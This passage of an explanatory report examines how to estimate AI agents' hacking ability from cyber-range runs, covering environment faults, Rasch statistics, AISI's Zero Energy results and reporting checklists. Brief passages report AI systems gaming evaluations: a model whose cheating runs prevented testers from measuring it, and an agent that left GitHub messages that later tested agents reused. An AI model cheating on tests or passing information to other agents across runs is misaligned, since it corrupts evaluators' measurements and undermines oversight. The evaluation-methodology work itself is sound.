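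The search found signs of environment problems in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. Two tasks show what lay behind such figures:

- On task 7, both agents failed all ten runs. A transcript showed that the agent could not download a file it needed, although the reviewers could open it in an ordinary browser.
- The instructions for task 79 named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really called "encrypt.py". This mistake directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

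The percentages don't measure how many failures the faults caused, because an agent may see an error message, work around it and fail for another reason. Both models faced the same tasks, so the gap between 40% and 13% probably also reflects how often each agent did things that triggered errors. Seah and colleagues believe the affected tasks were still solvable by other means, but that the success rates may be too low.

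A language model read the transcripts and flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks (those with an average pass rate below 50%) and in very few of the easy ones. In a Rasch fit, any effect of the missing connection would appear as high task difficulty. The difficulty may also have caused the attempts, since an agent that is stuck has more reason to search the internet.

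When the institutes removed the agents' Python tool but left Python installed, their success rate fell only slightly, because the agents ran Python from the command line instead. But token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. An accidentally missing tool might therefore barely affect the residuals but still be obvious from the token counts.

The transcripts also helped to rule out a low token limit as the cause of Model E's failures on Cybench. The model had reached its limit in about 81% of its failed runs, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. In the transcripts, the agent often repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, so it was probably wasting the tokens it had.

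Evaluators should read ordinary successes and failures as well as surprising ones. If they examine only unexpected successes, they will mostly find faults that helped the agent, and correcting only those faults will bias the ability estimate downwards. Automated reading makes a wider review practical, but Seah and colleagues warn that it misses problems and reports false ones.

### Control solvers, expert tests and repairs

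A weaker agent can serve as a control if it gets the same starting access, information and budget. If a judge rates a range's difficulty at 5 and the control agent's ability is 1, the control should succeed in about 2% of runs. If it succeeds in four of ten, the range's difficulty is closer to 1.4, and either the rating is wrong or there is a fault.

If the control agent fails all ten runs, we can conclude much less, only that the range's difficulty is probably about 2 or higher. A fault could still have reduced the difficulty from 5 to 3. The control agent may also fail because it misses an unintended route that a stronger agent would notice.

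A more informative test is to tell the weaker agent about the suspicious step the strong agent used. If the weaker agent then reaches the goal easily, that step was the main obstacle, and the evaluator needs to know whether it depended on a fault. If the weaker agent still fails, the rest of the attack probably required a lot of skill. A human expert can take the same test and can also judge whether the step would work on a real network. But a person's failure is weak evidence that a target is hard for agents, since people and agents find different tasks hard.

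Ideally, experts attack the finished range before any agent does. Their testing can reveal mistakes made while building the range, such as a wrong network connection, which a design review like the one for AISI's Zero Energy can't find. Because no agent has attacked the range yet, the experts' findings can't be biased by knowing which agent succeeded. They can still miss a fault, especially on a large network with no planted attack route.

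The most direct evidence comes from repairing the fault and running the same agent again. If nothing else changes and the agent's success rate falls sharply, the earlier result depended on the fault.

### Treating two versions as two targets

Once a fault is repaired, the evaluator can keep the old runs by giving the faulty and repaired versions separate difficulties. Suppose agents A and B have the same success rates as before, with 100 runs in every cell. A attempted target Y with the fault, and B attempted the repaired version. A's true lead is 1.39 logits.

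| Treatment of Y | Estimated lead of A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One target | 2.33 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Two targets | 1.39 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Two targets, after A also attempts the repaired version | 1.39 | 0.9 to 1.8 |

Treating Y as one target gives an interval that excludes the true lead. Treating its versions as separate targets removes this error but widens the interval, because only one agent has attempted each version and the agents can be compared only on X. When A attempts the repaired version and succeeds in 50% of runs, both agents have attempted the same version of Y, so the comparison can use Y again and the interval narrows.

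A's log-odds fell from 2 to 0 in the new runs, so the fault had raised them by 2 logits (95% interval 1.3 to 2.7). On a scale with X at 0, the faulty version has a difficulty of −0.61 and the repaired version 1.39. With only ten runs per version, the interval for the fault's effect would be about −0.3 to 4.3, so a few reruns may not be enough to show that the repair made a difference.

### When there is no clean rerun

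If the fault affected every solver equally and has not been fixed, re-estimating the target's difficulty is enough to compare agents, but not to support claims about the system the target was meant to represent.

Dropping the target is better when its results provide almost no evidence about hacking ability, for example because the flag was in a configuration file or nobody could reach the goal. Seah and colleagues suggest considering this for tasks that agents repeatedly failed because of environment problems. The remaining targets must still link the agents and cover the skill in question. Dropping a target merely because it misfits is risky, since it may be the only one that tests an unusual skill. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* reports and interprets its misfitting items without deleting any.

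When the target is too important to drop and too expensive to rerun, the evaluator can add a term for the fault:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + fF

Here F is 1 for runs with the fault and 0 for the others, and f is the fault's effect in logits. If every run had the fault, the data can't separate f from θ and b, so f needs a prior based on inspection or on similar faults.

In the earlier example, an agent succeeded in nine of ten runs on a range rated 3, so its ability appeared to be 5.2. If the rating has a standard deviation of 1, and experts estimate that the fault made the range 2 logits easier, also with a standard deviation of 1, the corrected ability is 2.2 + 3 − 2 = 3.2, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 6.7. With unlimited runs, the interval would still be 0.4 to 6.0, because more runs don't reduce the uncertainty in the rating or the size of the fault.

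AISI's HiBayES framework, which the joint exercise used, can fit such terms alongside others. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which group tasks by benchmark, and the estimate for each task draws on results from similar tasks. The best-fitting version included terms for the token limit, tools, prompt and temperature (which controls how random an AI model's output is). It also allowed success rates to vary more than they would if each task had a fixed chance of success. Higher temperatures reduced Model E's success, while changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. A fault indicator could be added to the statistical model in the same way, although the exercise did not test this.

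If nobody can defend a prior for the fault, the evaluator can report bounds on the agent's ability. Suppose transcripts show that an agent succeeded in nine of ten runs and relied on a fault in four of them. Counting those four as failures gives a success rate of 50%, and counting them as successes gives 90%, so the agent's ability lies between 0 and 2.2 logits above the target's difficulty, before allowing for chance. Discarding the four runs gives 83%, but this assumes that without the fault the agent would have succeeded in them at the same rate as in the other six. The lower bound is too high if the reviewers missed any use of the fault.

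Bounds can be too wide to rank agents, as with METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this scoring put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the same runs as successes put it far above Opus 4.6.

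## The Zero Energy result as a test case

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while a third had never solved it. Such results show which agents are above or below the target's difficulty, but not by how much. The range also had an environment fault. Even so, the run counts support some firm conclusions.

### How AISI built the range

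Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz, it has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers. Controlling one forest does not automatically give an attacker control of another. The network also has a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protection software on individual machines.

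AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The designers planted no route to the goal, which made construction errors harder to find. After its July incident, AISI promised extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, but the second check is impossible on a range with no intended route.

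The agents had to recover an administrator's password hash, starting without credentials and facing no active defenders. They also had no internet access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so they could not look up a solution during a run.

The range was probably easier to attack than a real company's network because it was small and its software lacked the security updates released since September. But it had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old servers to exploit, which made it harder. It also had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today.

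### The results

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solves | No solves |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building one, not AI attackers with human attackers.

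AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

The two Astra models can be ranked by their times but not by their success counts. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in at most 5 of 11. With a limit of 50 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs, since its median run used 73.1 million. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

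### What twelve successes and no failures imply

An agent with a true success rate of P succeeds in all of n independent runs with probability Pⁿ. The lowest rate that would produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

P = 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 runs this is 78%, so with 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on the range as built is above that figure, and its ability exceeds the range's difficulty by at least 1.3 logits. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes give limits of 76% and 1.2 logits. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run early. If that run counts as a failure, the limits fall to 66% and 0.7 logits.

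The same formula applied to failures gives an upper limit on GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Thesis9 and Constantin report that this model failed every attempt, without giving the number of attempts, so the table covers several possibilities:

| Failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol | Its success rate is below | Range's difficulty minus its ability is at least | GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is at least |
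|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | −0.5 logits | 2.4 logits |
| 5 | 45% | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 22% | 1.3 | 4.0 |

The last column holds whatever the range's difficulty is, provided that both models faced the same range. To see why, suppose GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs and the gap between the models is g. The difficulty, b, lies some distance x below GPT-6.2 Astra's ability and y above GPT-5.6 Sol's, with x + y = g. The chance of 12 successes for one model and 12 failures for the other is

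[1 / (1 + e^−x)]¹² × [1 / (1 + e^−y)]¹²

Nobody knows how b splits the gap, but the chance of the observed results is highest when b is exactly halfway, so that x and y are both g/2. In that case, the chance reaches 5% only if g is at least 4.0 logits. For any other value of b, the gap must be larger to reach 5%.

Adding the two separate limits of 1.3 logits (1.26 before rounding) would give only 2.5. That sum is too cautious for 95% confidence, because a gap that small would produce these results only if two unlikely events, each with a 5% chance, happened together.

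A lead of 4.0 logits means GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of success are more than 50 times GPT-5.6 Sol's. With only three failed runs, the odds would still be at least 11 times as high. The gap could be far larger, since the data don't give an upper limit. The lower limit on GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 0.1 logits below GPT-6.2 Astra's in each row.

These limits assume that the runs were independent. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and 12 runs of that length fit into four days only if some overlapped. Overlapping runs can influence each other. In July, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents AISI was testing used them. The agents on Zero Energy had no internet access, so they could not share information this way.

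### A lead on one range

The 4.0-logit lead is in the odds of finishing a whole attack, and a large number of steps magnifies differences in skill, as in the earlier example of a 32-step range. If Zero Energy took ten equally hard steps, finishing rates of 88% and 12% would mean a gap of only 2.9 logits at each step.

This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol looks smaller elsewhere. Based on the success rates given earlier, the lead is between 0.9 and 2.3 logits on the three lower tiers of Irregular's FrontierCyber. Averaging over challenges of different difficulty also makes gaps in log-odds look smaller. But the mismatch could equally be because Zero Energy suits the newer models unusually well, or because GPT-5.6 Sol was at a disadvantage on the range.

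### Did every model meet the same fault?

A network misconfiguration let the agents reach internal systems that should have been accessible only after they broke into the outer machines. The agents still had no login credentials. According to Thesis9, AISI treats this as a start from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network.

AISI attributes the mistake to the range's network rather than to particular runs, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same access. If all three models had this access, the estimated gaps between them would not change.

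If GPT-5.6 Sol instead faced a version without the fault, part of its deficit is due to the environment. Let f be the number of logits by which the fault made the range easier. The lower limit on the gap then falls from 4.0 to 4.0 − f. If f were 2, GPT-6.2 Astra would still be at least 2 logits ahead, but if f were 4 or more, the results would no longer show that it was better.

Alternatively, the unintended access may have been open to all three models, but an agent had to notice it and work out how to use it. If the Astra models did so and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, the older model was in practice attacking a harder network. Noticing such an opening is a hacking skill, so part of the gap would be real, but the gap would still exaggerate the newer models' advantage on networks without the unintended access. Transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs could show whether it ever used the access.

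### Three claims, three levels of support

Readers can take the result as evidence for three different claims, and the fault affects each of them differently.

**The newer models are much stronger than the older one.** The run counts support this well if the fault was shared. Evidence that doesn't depend on Zero Energy also supports it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at its High cyber threshold rather than Critical, and Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely deployed software. The claim would therefore still have support even if GPT-5.6 Sol's runs turned out not to be comparable, but the run counts could no longer be used to estimate the size of the gap.

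**The newer models can take over such a network from inside.** This claim has the most direct support, because the fault turned the test into a test of it. If an evaluator relabels the target as "Zero Energy with internal access", the limit of 78% applies to it. However, the agents' position differed somewhat from an ordinary foothold. An intruder who has taken over an employee's computer controls a machine inside the network and often has that employee's credentials. The agents had neither, but they could reach important servers that a well-divided network might block an employee's computer from reaching.

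The runs provide no direct evidence on whether the newer models can break in from outside. The chance of completing the attack from outside is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of finishing from there. If an ordinary entry leads to a position at least as good as the one the agents had, the results put the chance of finishing above 78%, but they don't constrain the chance of getting in. GPT-6 Astra's discoveries in FrontierCyber, including a flaw in a widely used database system, make it plausible that it could get into some networks, but they don't show that it could get into this one.

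The distinction also matters for OpenAI's Critical threshold. AISI says its results support the Critical rating because they show the models carrying out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. It is debatable whether an attack that skips the outer defences is "end-to-end", but OpenAI's rating need not depend on this, because the ability to develop exploits for unknown flaws is enough on its own to meet the threshold.

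### What the original research adds

AISI's account of how the agents reached the goal is evidence that the fault left them more than routine work. If only routine work had remained, a 100% success rate would be unremarkable. According to the technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

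In terms of the model, this suggests the range was still hard even after the fault made it easier. But b can't be estimated from this, because nobody has measured how many logits a newly invented technique is worth. It also matters whether the new techniques would work on real networks or only exploited quirks of the simulation. Expert reviewers could judge that from the transcripts.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, it served as a control, and its failures support the same conclusion because they show that internal access alone was not enough for a model from earlier in the same year. If it had ten or more runs, the difficulty of the range with the fault was at least about 1 logit above its ability.

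### How much weight the result can bear

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time and that AISI had expected the range to last much longer. The same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the public version has tighter safeguards, according to Thesis9, which cites The Guardian.

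Several facts support reading the result as strong evidence. The range was new, so no published solution could have been in the models' training data. The success rate was too high to be luck. AISI also describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve performance.

That description holds for the range as built, but the result could overstate what the models can do against a company's network with working outer defences. AISI had switched off some protections, including one that guards stored credentials, a common target in this kind of attack. It also did not test whether the agents could avoid detection, and active defenders might have noticed an agent that spent 15 hours experimenting on their servers.

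The fault also shows that the network AISI built differed from the reviewed design in at least one important way, and the rest of the range may contain other differences that nobody has noticed.

Finally, Zero Energy is a single target, and AISI can't say precisely how much harder it is than The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in FrontierCyber's hardest tier, so "hardened" covers some targets that this model always defeats and some it has never defeated.

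The result is strong evidence that the newer models can take over a small, well-configured network once they are inside and nobody is watching, but weak evidence about whether they could take it over from the internet.

### The repeat test that would settle it

AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If it runs GPT-6.2 Astra from both, the possible outcomes point to different conclusions:

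| From outside | From a foothold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | The fault was not needed for success |
| Usually fails | Usually succeeds | The model can take over the network but can't reliably get in |
| Usually fails | Usually fails | The fault gave more than an ordinary foothold |

Twelve runs from each starting point would be enough to detect a large effect. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least 4 of 12 runs from outside, the contrast with its earlier 12 successes in 12 runs would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If it failed all 12, the calculation used for the two models would apply to the two versions of the range, and the outside start would be at least 4.0 logits harder than the faulty one.

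The comparison works only if AISI repairs the fault and keeps everything else the same, including the model version, scaffold and token budget. Newer security updates or working credential protection would also make the range harder. Running GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two starting points would show whether its failures came from a lack of skill or from a worse position.

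## What an evaluation report should state

A reader can get from an agent's success rate, P, to its ability by rearranging the Rasch formula:

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P))

Any error in b, the difficulty of the target, or in the log-odds directly affects the estimate of ability, θ. Readers can check the log-odds only if they have the run counts. They also need to know which combination of AI model, scaffold and budget the evaluator tested, because θ describes only that combination.

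### The reporting list

| | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Goal, and information given to the solver | Treating a guided or narrow task as a full attack |
| | Intended and actual starting access | Crediting the agent with steps that a fault made unnecessary |
| | Defences on and off | Applying the result to better-defended systems |
| | Date of the last security updates | Mistaking success on outdated software for success on current software |
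| | Known faults, and which runs they affected | Counting a fault as skill or as difficulty |
| | How the evaluator checked the finished system | Assuming that the system matches its design |
| Solver | Exact model version | Attributing one version's results to another |
| | Scaffold and tools | Attributing the scaffold's contribution to the model |
| | Token and time limits | Mistaking a small budget for low ability |
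| | Safeguards on or off | Counting refusals as lack of skill |
| | Runs started and excluded, with reasons | Raising the success rate by dropping failures |
| Estimate | Result of every run on every target | Hiding very different targets behind one average |
| | Statistical model and any priors | Taking an assumption for a finding |
| | Zero point and unit of the scale | Comparing numbers from different scales |
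| | Source of the difficulty values | Treating a judge's guess as a measurement |
| | Intervals, and what they cover | Claiming too much precision |
| | Misfit | Overlooking a faulty target or an unusual agent |
| | Results with and without doubtful targets | Resting a claim on one suspect target |

An evaluation report should state both the agent's intended starting access and its actual starting access, because a judge rates difficulty based on the intended access, while the success rate reflects the access the agent actually had. AISI disclosed both for Zero Energy, so readers can reinterpret that result as a test that started inside the network.

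A statement that a range had no known faults is only as reliable as the search for them. Suppose one range in four has a serious fault. If a check finds 80% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 25% to 6%. If the check finds only 20% of them, the chance is still 21%. Evaluators rarely know these detection rates, but readers can roughly estimate them if they know whether experts attacked the finished system or only reviewed its design.

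A report should state which checkpoint (saved version) of a model was tested, because developers update models without renaming them. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Scaffolds can make a similar difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-deployment tests had measured. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recommends that makers of hacking tools test at least two models, to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Separating the two also requires running at least one of the models in a second scaffold.

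A report can describe the solver briefly. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, lists each agent's scaffold and its version number, the model version, and the service that ran the model. It also prints an example prompt, which includes a limit of 500 rounds and a rule that access through the simulation's own infrastructure doesn't count as success.

Exclusions can change a result more than any of these settings. Suppose an evaluator starts 14 runs, excludes four and reports nine successes in ten, which gives log-odds of 2.2. If the four excluded runs were ordinary failures, the correct count is 9 of 14, and the log-odds are 0.6. Readers need the reason for each exclusion to tell which figure is right.

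The results file should also include each run's date and environment version. If someone discovers a fault later, analysts can then give the faulty and repaired versions separate difficulties instead of discarding all the runs.

### How existing standards compare

Existing proposals cover much of what the list requires about the solver and the estimate, but little about the target. Many of them grew out of question-and-answer tests, which have no target system that someone could misconfigure.

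*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) comes closest to recommending that evaluators publish the response matrix. It recommends publishing each item's content and score statistics, the test conditions and the models' responses. To show that this is practical, it presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. OpenEval's format separates the original item from the version that the model received, which is the nearest equivalent to recording intended and actual starting access.

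The paper also gives an example of what averages can hide. bAbI Task 15 is meant to test simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. An analysis sorted the 1,000 questions into three groups based on which models got them right, and the groups closely matched the correct answers. For instance, all the questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. The scores therefore seem to partly reflect which animals a model tends to name. The same analysis of hacking results might show that success depends on something irrelevant, such as the server software hosting a challenge.

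*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common file format for evaluation results. The main record lists who ran the evaluation, their relationship to the developer, the model, its settings and what each score means. An optional second file holds the individual results, which for agents can include every tool call. Such files contain enough information to fit an item response model, as the paper does for three benchmarks.

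They also show why a report should give the context of a score. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on the MMLU benchmark with one version of the test software and 48.8% with another, a difference of 0.6 logits with no change to the model. The fields they describe don't include a target's patch date or known faults, so a cyber evaluator would have to add these as free-form details.

NIST has published guidance in two parts, the first of which is NIST AI 800-2, a draft released for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers agents as well as language models, and that one of the draft's three sections deals with analysing and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for suitably qualified claims.

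The second part, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, followed in February. It recommends that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. It also illustrates why readers need to know where difficulty values come from. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the difficulty estimated from 22 language models' answers was only weakly related to the labels that the question writers had assigned.

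*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends documenting every prompt change made to improve performance, along with its effect. But it does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the design of scaffolds and test environments. Those are the areas where evaluators are most likely to confuse an agent's ability with a target's weakness.

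*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed checklist for reports on dangerous capability evaluations, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers the exact model version, active safeguards, number of runs, uncertainty and a human or other comparison. It also covers which results would disprove the report's conclusions, and whether the evaluators registered these conditions in advance. Cyber reports should include this information too, because it stops a developer from redefining "hardened" after an agent has succeeded.

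Version 1 of STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. This is probably true of the questions about the solver, but the questions about the test itself cover the number of items, their format and the grading, not the state of the target. A cyber version would need a new part on that. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) supports this addition because it lists difficulty among the things evaluators must make clear and, ideally, open to inspection.

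### Two published evaluations against the list

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra both appeared in 2026, and they differ in what they disclose:

| | UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3 | Irregular on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Inside the network, for the range | Not given in general |
| Defences | No defenders or defensive tools on the range | One disabled browser defence |
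| Known faults and checks of the build | Not given | Not given |
| Scaffold | Not given | Not given |
| Token budget | 100 million on the range | Not given |
| Safeguards | Off for closed US models; Kimi K3's own did not stop it | Not given |
| Number of runs | 10 on the range | Not given |
| Results | Range successes, and benchmark tasks by milestone | Totals and rates by suite or difficulty tier |
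| Intervals | Yes, for the benchmark and overall ability | None |
| Statistical model | Inspired by item response theory, with details in earlier reports | None |
| Difficulty values | Not given | Predicted tiers, without their source |
| Misfit | Not given | Not given |

UK AISI and CAISI disclosed enough about the range to make the limits of their conclusion clear. They claim only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also say that the range deliberately includes an attack path. They report that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, so readers can calculate a 95% interval for its success rate, from under 1% to about 45%.

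The assessment breaks down its results on the ExploitBench benchmark by milestone. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any code on the target) on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. This breakdown is more informative than the overall scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, but it doesn't show which tasks were hard. The assessment is also marked as updated on 12 August, almost three weeks after its release, but doesn't list the changes.

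Irregular gives good evidence that some of GPT-6 Astra's successes did not depend on a quirk of the test system. The model's attack on a widely used database system worked on several release lines, including the latest. Irregular also discloses that it had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which confines code from websites, and explains that a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

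The totals are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular doesn't say how many both solved. Suppose that each model made one attempt per challenge. Without assumptions about how the difficulties are distributed, only the challenges that exactly one model solved can reveal the gap in ability:

| Solved only by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved only by GPT-6 Astra | Estimated gap |
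|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | ln(56/4) = 2.6 logits |
| 20 | 72 | ln(72/20) = 1.3 logits |

Both rows match the published totals. Listing the result for each challenge under a coded name would show which row is closer to the actual results. If Irregular allowed several attempts per challenge and counted it as solved when any attempt succeeded, even the totals don't measure single-run success rates.

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets" but doesn't define the term. Unless Irregular describes their defences, readers can't compare these targets with Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra defeated in every completed run.

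### Would publishing all this spoil the tests or help attackers?

Published challenges can end up in training data. Canada's industry department, ISED, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that developers could also use them to generate similar training material. It concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a benchmark to reduce this risk substantially. Transcripts are also risky to publish because they may contain working attacks on software that companies still use. For this reason, Irregular gave only general descriptions of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found.

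Most of the list isn't test material, though. Run counts, token budgets and intervals don't help anyone solve a challenge. Evaluators can even publish the results for each target if they replace target names with code names. Entries such as "target 17, agent C, run 4, failed, 38 million tokens" are enough for readers to refit the statistical model, look for misfit and leave out a doubtful target.

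Coded results don't show why a target misfits, so someone outside the evaluation team needs to see the target. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests several ways to control access. Evaluators can hold back some items for later tests, give access only to verified researchers who accept terms of use, or publish after a fixed delay. A much higher score on public items than on held-back ones can suggest that the model was trained on the public items, but only if the two sets are equally hard or the analysis corrects for the difference. According to the paper, nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work in practice.

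McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the most sensitive details to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and include its statement in the public report. ISED likewise recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted institutions and developers. The public would get an account of how the evaluators created and validated a sensitive dataset, possibly with artificial examples, instead of the dataset itself.

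A third party's statement is useful only if it specifies what the reviewer checked. Readers can't tell from "We reviewed the evaluation" whether anyone looked for faults in the range. If a government institute built the range, the reviewer should come from outside that institute.

Describing a known fault could help the next agent exploit it. Evaluators can publish the fault's effect immediately and the technical details after they have repaired it.

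### Does the list cost too much before a release?

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation teams often work under intense time pressure because developers release models on tight commercial schedules. But many of the entries should take little time to report, because they are settings that the evaluators had to choose before the first run, and the results of each run already exist. Software from Batzner and colleagues converts logs from Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, into their format and preserves tool calls, token use, limits and the configuration of the test environment.

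Evaluation records often omit even items that are easy to report. Across the 31 evaluation formats in their collection, an average of only 23% of records included the maximum number of tokens, and 30% included the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate. Effort can hardly be the main reason for leaving out a token limit. Some of these gaps may have arisen when contributors copied scores from papers or leaderboards without the settings.

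Expert attacks on the finished range, reruns after a repair and tests in a second scaffold take a lot of time. An evaluator who has only a few days should start with the items that could reverse the release decision, especially known faults, safeguards and the token budget. The statistical fit can wait if the results for each run are available.

A report published quickly can still include its gaps, as the Kimi K3 assessment did. UK AISI and CAISI published the assessment one week after the model's release, called it preliminary, and explained that the model's hosting had limited which tests they could run. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once its weights were public. STREAM asks developers to state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which indicates how much checking was possible.

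Leaving items out may also force others to pay to repeat the runs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the much higher cost of testing agents.

### One result, written badly and well

This claim about an invented agent, K, contains a correct success rate:

> Agent K can autonomously take over hardened corporate networks, with a success rate of 91%.

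It omits the starting access, defences, budget and number of runs, and it extends a result on one network to networks in general. A better account of the same test is longer and less impressive:

> In October 2026, evaluators tested agent K on one simulated company network of 25 machines. K consists of model M (version of 3 September) in scaffold S 1.4, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run and safeguards off. The evaluators told K only to gain administrator control. The machines had security updates up to 1 September and ran automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. The designers intended K to start from the internet, but a firewall error also let it reach two internal servers, for which it had no password. Experts who attacked the finished network before the test missed this error, and a reviewer later found it in the transcripts. K succeeded in 10 of 11 completed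 runs (91%, with a 95% interval from 59% to almost 100%). The evaluators excluded a twelfth run because the host machine crashed. After they repaired the firewall, K succeeded in 3 of 10 runs (30%, interval 7% to 65%). A Rasch model of 14 agents and 40 targets puts K's ability at 2.1 logits, where 0 is the average difficulty of 12 anchor targets. The 95% interval, from resampling both runs and targets, is 1.2 to 3.0. All difficulties come from agents' results, and the faulty and repaired networks count as separate targets. Excluding both lowers the estimate to 1.8 (0.8 to 2.8). Two other targets fit the model poorly, but dropping them changes the estimate by less than 0.1. The results of every run are available under coded target names. When nobody responds to the attack, K can usually take over this network if it can reach the internal servers, and sometimes can from the internet alone.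 The test did not measure how K performs against active defenders.
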